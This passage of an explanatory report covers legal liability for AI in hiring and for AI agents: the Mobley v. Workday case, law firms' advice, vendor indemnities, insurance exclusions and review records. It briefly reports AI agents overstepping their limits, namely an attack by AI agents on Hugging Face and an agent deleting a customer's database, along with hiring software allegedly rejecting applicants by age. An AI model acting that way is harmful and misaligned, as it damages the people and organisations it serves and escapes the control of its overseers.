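The plaintiffs also allege, but haven't proved, that no human was involved in their rejections. Mobley infers this from the hour his rejections arrived. But an email at 1.50 a.m. might come from a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence. Under Judge Lin's 2025 order, an applicant screened out only by the employer's own criteria doesn't belong in the collective, because Workday's role would then be no different from that of a spreadsheet maker.

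There have been few lawsuits over automated hiring decisions. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* say this is because many applicants don't know that employers use hiring software. A claim can also fail without the court having to determine whether the employer used AI, as happened in two recent decisions that Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) discuss in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*.

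In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff has to identify a practice, show a significant disparity and connect the two. She doesn't have to prove that no human was involved. A human reviewer matters mainly to the connection, because the employer can say that the reviewer's judgement, not the score, produced the result. The employer would lose that argument if it delegated the whole job to an AI agent. Suppose an agent opens the 2,000 applications in the earlier example, rejects 1,520 people overnight and emails them all. Nobody could attribute the ratio of 0.6 to a recruiter's judgement, and the agent's log would show when it rejected each person.

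The vendor of an AI agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and invites them to apply would find it harder to deny that the employer had delegated a hiring function to its product. The vendor might also count as an employment agency. Mobley lost on that theory because he had found the jobs himself, but such an agent does much of what a recruitment agency does.

An AI agent that plans its own steps might make it harder for plaintiffs to identify a specific discriminatory practice. Workday's skills match presumably applies one method to every applicant for a given job, which gives the plaintiffs a specific practice to challenge. An agent might instead look up one applicant's employer, test another's writing and reject a third for a gap in her CV. Title VII partly addresses this by letting a plaintiff challenge the whole decision process if she shows that its parts can't be separated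 for analysis. She would still need the pass rates for each group, which the employer would have only if it had recorded who applied.

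## What lawyers advise organisations to do

Lawyers repeatedly tell organisations to do six things about AI: list every AI system in use, put a person with real authority in charge of consequential decisions, test outcomes by group, keep records such as who applied for a job, renegotiate vendor contracts, and check their insurance. Most of the published advice comes from client alerts, short articles in which law firms explain a new ruling or statute and advertise themselves. The same lawyers may be blunter with paying clients.

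### The six recommendations

| Advice | Risk it answers | Authority that lawyers cite |
|---|---|---|
| List every AI system and give each an owner | Staff or vendors run AI agents that nobody approved | *Amazon v. Perplexity*, on whether the user or the AI agent is accessing a website |
| Put a person with authority over consequential decisions | Nobody overrides a discriminatory or mistaken result | *Mobley v. Workday*; Colorado's Act |
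| Test outcomes by group | Disparate impact | Title VII; the EEOC's 2023 guidance; New York City's audit law |
| Keep records of criteria, reasons and reviews | The organisation can't explain a decision | *Mobley*; Colorado's Act |
| Renegotiate vendor contracts | The deployer pays for the vendor's error | The EEOC's 2023 guidance; *Mobley* |
| Check insurance | Nobody covers the loss | The insurers' own wordings |

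The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (November 2026) summarises a discussion that the law firm Foley held with general counsel, the senior lawyers inside companies. Most of them found it hard to list their AI agents, because some come inside vendors' products and enthusiastic employees build others. The article recommends giving each agent a named owner, a defined scope, a list of systems it may access and a point at which it must stop, as rigorously as a company delegates authority to sign contracts. The legal reason it gives is that the law on who is responsible for an agent's access to systems remains unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that shops for its user. A plainer reason is that Illinois and Colorado require employers to tell people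 about AI in hiring, and employers can't do that for software they don't know they have.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human review of any action by an AI agent that can have legal, financial or regulatory consequences. It describes this review as partly a substitute for contract terms the customer couldn't get. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a British guide from January 2026, recommends that a manager supervise AI systems as they would staff and sign off decisions that carry key risks.

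Lawyers can now also cite a ruling of 7 May 2026 against the federal government, which had blamed ChatGPT for ending research grants over the viewpoints they expressed. According to Mondaq, Judge Colleen McMahon compared that defence to a comedian's catchphrase, "the devil made me do it".

Lawyers base their advice to test by group on Title VII and New York City's audit law. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips added, in an alert on the EEOC's guidance, that employers should run any self-audit through lawyers so that privilege might protect the results. Workday's success in keeping its bias tests from the *Mobley* plaintiffs supports that advice. But an employer that wants to rely on good results in court, as Connecticut's new law encourages, will generally have to disclose them. It can run a privileged test first, fix what it finds, and then commission a second test that it is willing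 to publish.

### Whether lawsuits produced the advice

Much of this advice predates the July 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, which let Mobley sue Workday as a legal agent and has appeared in many alerts since. In 2023, Sheppard Mullin's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employee Selection Procedures* told employers to make staff seek approval before using algorithmic tools, audit the results, ask vendors how they had tested for disparate impact, and put indemnification and cooperation clauses in their contracts. In August 2023, Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Breaks New Ground by Settling First-Ever AI Discrimination Lawsuit* recommended testing, audits, training and "a healthy dose of human judgment". Together, the two alerts covered four of the six recommendations, or something close to them, and neither mentioned Mobley's case.

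Sheppard Mullin was explaining the EEOC's May 2023 guidance, and Fisher Phillips was explaining the agency's settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant who reapplied with a later birth date got an interview. The company paid $365,000 to more than 200 people and denied wrongdoing. So a lawsuit prompted some of the early advice, but the government brought it under an old law, over a crude age limit. Littler noted at the time that the EEOC's guidance made no new policy and that guidelines from 1978 generally governed the question.

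After Judge Lin allowed the age claims to proceed collectively, Fisher Phillips' second alert, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), again recommended human oversight, training and monitoring. The main additions were contractual assurances from vendors and clear written reasons for hiring decisions, with a warning against vague "fit scores". Two weeks later, Dickinson Wright (2025) also told employers to record their criteria, their reasons and any human review. Sheppard Mullin had covered vendor contracts two years earlier, so the emphasis on written reasons is the change most likely due to *Mobley*.

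The first alerts on the case support this modest reading. In *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, on the July 2024 ruling, Cooley advised employers and developers to understand how their software works and what part it plays in hiring, and to watch the case. The alert described no new kind of compliance, as it probably would have if the ruling had required one.

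*Mobley* gave lawyers a new authority to cite for their existing advice. By April 2026, the EEOC's AI guidance had been withdrawn, and Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) was warning employers that private plaintiffs could still bring the claims the agency had stopped pursuing, citing *Mobley* as an example. Some lawyers go further than the court has. A September 2026 guide in The National Law Review states that employers who use Workday's screening "will also be liable" for its decisions, depending on their contracts and circumstances, although no court has found that the software discriminates.

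This comparison covers a handful of alerts, and firms time their alerts to rulings, so the alerts would cite lawsuits whatever had prompted the advice. The effect of statutes is easier to trace. They account for the most specific instructions, such as giving candidates ten business days' notice in New York City. Colorado's Act turned "keep a human involved" into a definition that a reviewer can fail to meet.

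Security incidents seem to have made lawyers' advice more urgent more than they have changed it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (November 2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face and two lawsuits against OpenAI. It also describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two senators announced on 1 October, which could make businesses that run AI agents, as well as the companies that build them, civilly and criminally liable for hacking. But months before that attack, Squire Patton Boggs and Clifford Chance had already recommended limits on what AI agents may do. Clifford Chance's examples include an AI agent that deletes a database, which is roughly what happened to Replit's customer in 2025.

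Insurance is the only recommendation with a clear recent cause. It is missing from the two 2023 alerts and the two 2025 alerts, and appears in 2026, when standard exclusions for AI came into use. Lawsuits may have influenced lawyers' advice indirectly, by leading insurers to exclude AI. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* lists *Mobley* among the cases that led insurers to broaden their exclusions, alongside disputes over copyright, privacy and securities. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a count by the broker Gallagher, in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025. The largest categories it names are patents, copyright and privacy, not hiring.

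### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A liability cap is the most a party will pay in total. These terms determine which party ends up paying, but the rejected applicant can still sue whoever the law allows.

According to Clifford Chance, vendors usually supply AI agents "as is", without promising that they are accurate or suitable. Any indemnity tends to cover only claims that the software infringes intellectual property. Vendors typically cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid and exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses an AI agent is most likely to cause. Some jurisdictions don't let vendors exclude certain kinds of liability, such as liability for negligently causing death or injury, but that seldom helps with an office task. Dickinson Wright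 reports that a large AI provider, which it doesn't name, has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Suppose a university pays a vendor $30,000 a year, and rejected applicants win a settlement of $365,000, the sum iTutorGroup paid. If the contract excludes third-party claims, the university recovers nothing. Without that exclusion, but with a cap of one year's fees, it recovers at most $30,000 and bears at least $335,000. With an indemnity for discrimination claims capped at five times the fees, it recovers $150,000. Only an uncapped indemnity covers the whole sum, and only if the vendor can pay. In the case of the deleted printing design, a clause excluding lost data might defeat the university's $6,000 claim against its vendor.

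Clifford Chance acknowledges that customers of off-the-shelf products may have no power to negotiate, but it expects vendors to make concessions, as they did with earlier online software. At a minimum, it says, the terms should let the customer meet its own legal duties. For an AI agent, that means access to logs, a way to suspend the agent, and the vendor's help in an investigation. Sheppard Mullin seems to have anticipated this need in its 2023 cooperation clause, given the dispute in *Mobley* over who had to produce the applicant data.

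A deployer's conduct can affect what it recovers from the vendor. The Legal 500's *The Evolving Role Of AI In The Workplace* (2026) tells employers to use AI products only for their documented purposes. If the documented use includes a person reviewing each recommendation, an employer that skips the review may give the vendor a reason to refuse to indemnify it.

### Insurance exclusions

Until recently most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a loss it caused. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against injury and damage claims.

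The narrowest of these exclusions, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. In these policies, that category includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The exclusion defines generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An AI agent built on a language model clearly qualifies. A tool that only scores applications might qualify if a score counts as a "response". Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader form that also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

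The words "arising out of" matter as much as the definition. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that courts read them broadly, so the exclusion could apply to a claim only loosely connected to AI. For example, an insurer could refuse cover for a defamatory letter that a manager rewrote from a chatbot's draft.

General liability policies commonly exclude employment disputes, so a hiring claim is more likely to fall under employment practices insurance. Fenwick reports that insurers are also narrowing their AI cover in employment practices, cyber, professional and directors' policies, sometimes through a changed definition that is easy to miss. A single policy may therefore not cover the whole risk.

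The insurer W. R. Berkley went furthest, with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), presented at a Lloyd's market forum in April 2026, sets out an absolute exclusion in similar terms. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, whoever used it. It specifically includes inadequate policies or training on AI and promises made by a chatbot, so it would apply to Air Canada's case. Because any use of AI triggers the exclusion, an organisation would have no cover however good its human reviewers were.

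Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual insurance policy that applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured's alleged use of generative AI. Because the exclusion includes alleged use, an insurer might have grounds to deny an employer cover if an applicant alleged that AI had rejected her, even if a simple rule had done it. The firm reminds policyholders that they can negotiate such terms.

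It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the standard forms. He told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading case had tested how courts would read the wording. Some insurers have instead added AI cover, and Squire Patton Boggs mentions an AXA extension to cyber cover for some generative AI risks.

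Where cover remains available, human review can affect its price. Hopkins suggests that insurers ask applicants who will check the AI system's output, what qualifications they have, and how the organisation trains its users. According to The Legal 500's account of the Foley discussion, some insurers already adjust prices and limits based on the answers. An organisation should answer carefully, because the insurer may be able to contest a claim if the organisation said that a qualified person checks every output and its logs contradict this.

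### Review records as evidence

Squire Patton Boggs recommends detailed logs so that, if something goes wrong, an organisation can prove it followed its safety procedures. Das (2026), in *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era*, recommends logs that nobody can alter, showing which AI agent acted, for whom and with what data. Das is an engineer at a security company that would benefit from spending on such logs, but under California's SB 947 the employer has to prove how it used a system, which would be hard without records.

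The same log can also prove that human review was not meaningful. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial is a simple average of total hours over the number of cases. The *Mobley* judge drew an inference from the time on a single email. An employer's rules might promise that a manager reviews every rejection, while its log shows one manager approving 400 in 40 minutes, or six seconds each. A plaintiff's lawyer could then cite the employer's own policy to show what should have happened.

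Recorded review times can mislead in the employer's favour or against it. A file left open through lunch looks like an hour's careful reading, while a manager who read the applications on paper and then entered forty decisions in two minutes looks careless. A short written reason is better evidence because it can show that the reviewer knew something about the application that wasn't in the score, though a reviewer can also have software write the reason.

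In a 2026 survey reported by Governance Intelligence, general counsel listed the creation of "new discoverable data", meaning material that the other side in a lawsuit can demand, among their main concerns about AI. Recording less is risky where a statute requires records or puts the burden of proof on the employer, and deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can bring court sanctions. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI compliance* that it is also unclear when an AI agent's activity becomes a record that regulated firms must keep. An organisation has more control over what it promises, and its policy shouldn't claim that it reviews every case if it can't.

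### Human review as shield or fiction

Most alerts present human review as protection, and the legal tests partly support this view, because meaningful review can satisfy an employer's special duties or remove them. Human review also gives the employer a witness who can explain to a jury why it rejected an applicant, which software can't do convincingly.

The sceptical view is that organisations often keep a human reviewer for legal protection rather than real oversight. General counsel at the Foley discussion heard a milder version, that it becomes less practical for a person to approve every action as AI agents link more steps together. The experiments with résumés and permission prompts make the sceptical view hard to dismiss, especially where software has rejected most applicants before anyone reads a file.

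A fictitious review can harm an employer more than no review. In a claim of intentional discrimination, the employer has to give a legitimate reason for rejecting the applicant. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), jurors who don't believe that reason may infer discrimination from their disbelief together with the applicant's initial evidence. An article republished by Mondaq explains this rule and applies it to employers who say they relied on the software in good faith. The rule applies with more force to an employer who testifies that a recruiter judged the applicant unqualified, when the log shows that the recruiter never opened her file.

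According to the article, jurors are likely to be hostile. It cites Pew Research Center surveys in which more than eight in ten Americans were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions and about two-thirds wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to make them. Survey respondents haven't heard any evidence, so their answers are a poor guide to a particular verdict, and most cases settle first. But the surveys give employers a reason to avoid having to defend a review that didn't happen. Human review protects an organisation when a person actually reviewed the decision and a law gives weight to that review. An organisation that can't manage this for every decision is better protected if it reviews fewer decisions properly and discloses that the rest are automated.

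### How in-house lawyers are responding

Corporate legal departments have themselves adopted AI quickly. *AI Adoption Doubles in Corporate Legal Departments* (Construction SuperConference, 2026) reports a survey by FTI Consulting and the software company Relativity in which 87 per cent of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, up from 44 per cent in 2025. The *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2026) found only 36 per cent of departments in "active deployment". *How to Safeguard Human Judgment in Legal AI Adoption* (Miller, 2026) cites a later survey by the same association that put use among individual in-house professionals at 67 per cent. The surveys asked different questions, and a department where one lawyer has tried a chatbot can report use but not deployment.

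Organisations' controls are less advanced than their use of AI. In a survey of in-house teams, Lexology's *Who owns AI risk when nobody fully owns AI governance?* found that more than 75 per cent were past the pilot stage, but only 14 per cent had fully implemented a framework for governing AI, and 13 per cent felt prepared for coming regulation. Only 20 per cent said the legal department was the main owner of AI governance, so in most organisations the lawyers giving this advice don't control whether anyone follows it.

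General counsel are stricter with the firms they hire. Barker (2026) reports a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel and senior legal leaders, 82 per cent of whom expected outside firms to track and share their use of AI on client matters. Icertis, which has an interest in the subject because it sells contract software, found that human review of AI activity was already the exception for nearly 10 per cent of legal professionals.

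### A department that wants to automate a search

Suppose a department at a private university in Colorado is hiring a lecturer in spring 2027, after the state's new Act takes effect. The department expects 240 applicants and wants an AI agent to rank them, take minutes at the four-person committee's meetings and send the rejections.

Counsel would probably restrict the ranking more than any other part of the plan. Reading all 240 files once, at six minutes each, takes 24 hours, or six hours for each committee member. Reading only the top 40 takes each member one hour, but the five hours saved come entirely from leaving 200 applicants unread, which is what attracts claims. Counsel could instead advise members to read every file, record their views before seeing the ranking, and then reread the files of anyone they rejected but the software rated highly. If there are 15 such applicants, the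 second reading takes another hour and a half in total.

The department may fairly object that it has bought software that makes the work take longer. With 240 applicants, the best advice may be not to rank them at all. With 2,400, a first reading would take each member 60 hours, so counsel might accept a ranking if someone also reads a sample of the low-ranked files and the university tests the results by group.

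Testing is difficult in a single small search. If the software puts 27 of 140 men and 13 of 100 women in its top 40, women get through at about two-thirds of the men's rate, below the 0.8 guideline. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The university would need to pool results from several searches or ask the vendor for combined figures.

Colorado's duties of notice, explanation and review apply to any ranking that influences the outcome, even if the committee reads every file. The Act's concession to schools covered by the federal student-records law probably wouldn't help, because job applicants aren't students.

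Counsel would likely refuse to have the committee's deliberations transcribed in full for the minutes. Members discuss confidential references, and perhaps an applicant's health or the university's legal advice. Federal rules require universities to keep for two years any hiring records they make, so the department couldn't transcribe the meeting and then delete an awkward remark about someone's age. Rejected applicants might well prefer a transcript, and a transcript of a fair discussion would help the university too, but counsel has to decide before knowing what anyone will say. The chair could instead dictate the decision and the reasons for each candidate under the published criteria, let the software format them, and check the result while the members still remember the meeting.

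The AI agent could send the rejections, provided that it doesn't choose the recipients or the reasons. The chair would approve a final list, and the AI agent would send an agreed letter only to those addresses, starting with a handful. Counsel would refuse to let it reject people as it ranks them, because nobody can unsend a rejection to the best candidate. A letter sent an hour after a midnight application could also lead a court to infer that the decision was automated, as the judge did in *Mobley*. The AI agent also shouldn't write individual explanations, because it could produce a plausible reason that no committee member held, and the university would then have to defend it. The plain-language notice that Colorado requires can draw on the chair's record, and a person should read it before it goes out.

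Before agreeing to any of this, counsel would ask for the vendor's contract and the university's employment practices insurance policy. If the vendor caps its liability at the subscription fee and the insurer excludes AI, a claim over the ranking would fall almost entirely on the university. Saving four people five hours each wouldn't justify that risk, so counsel would advise the department to keep using the agent for letters and formatting minutes but do the ranking itself.
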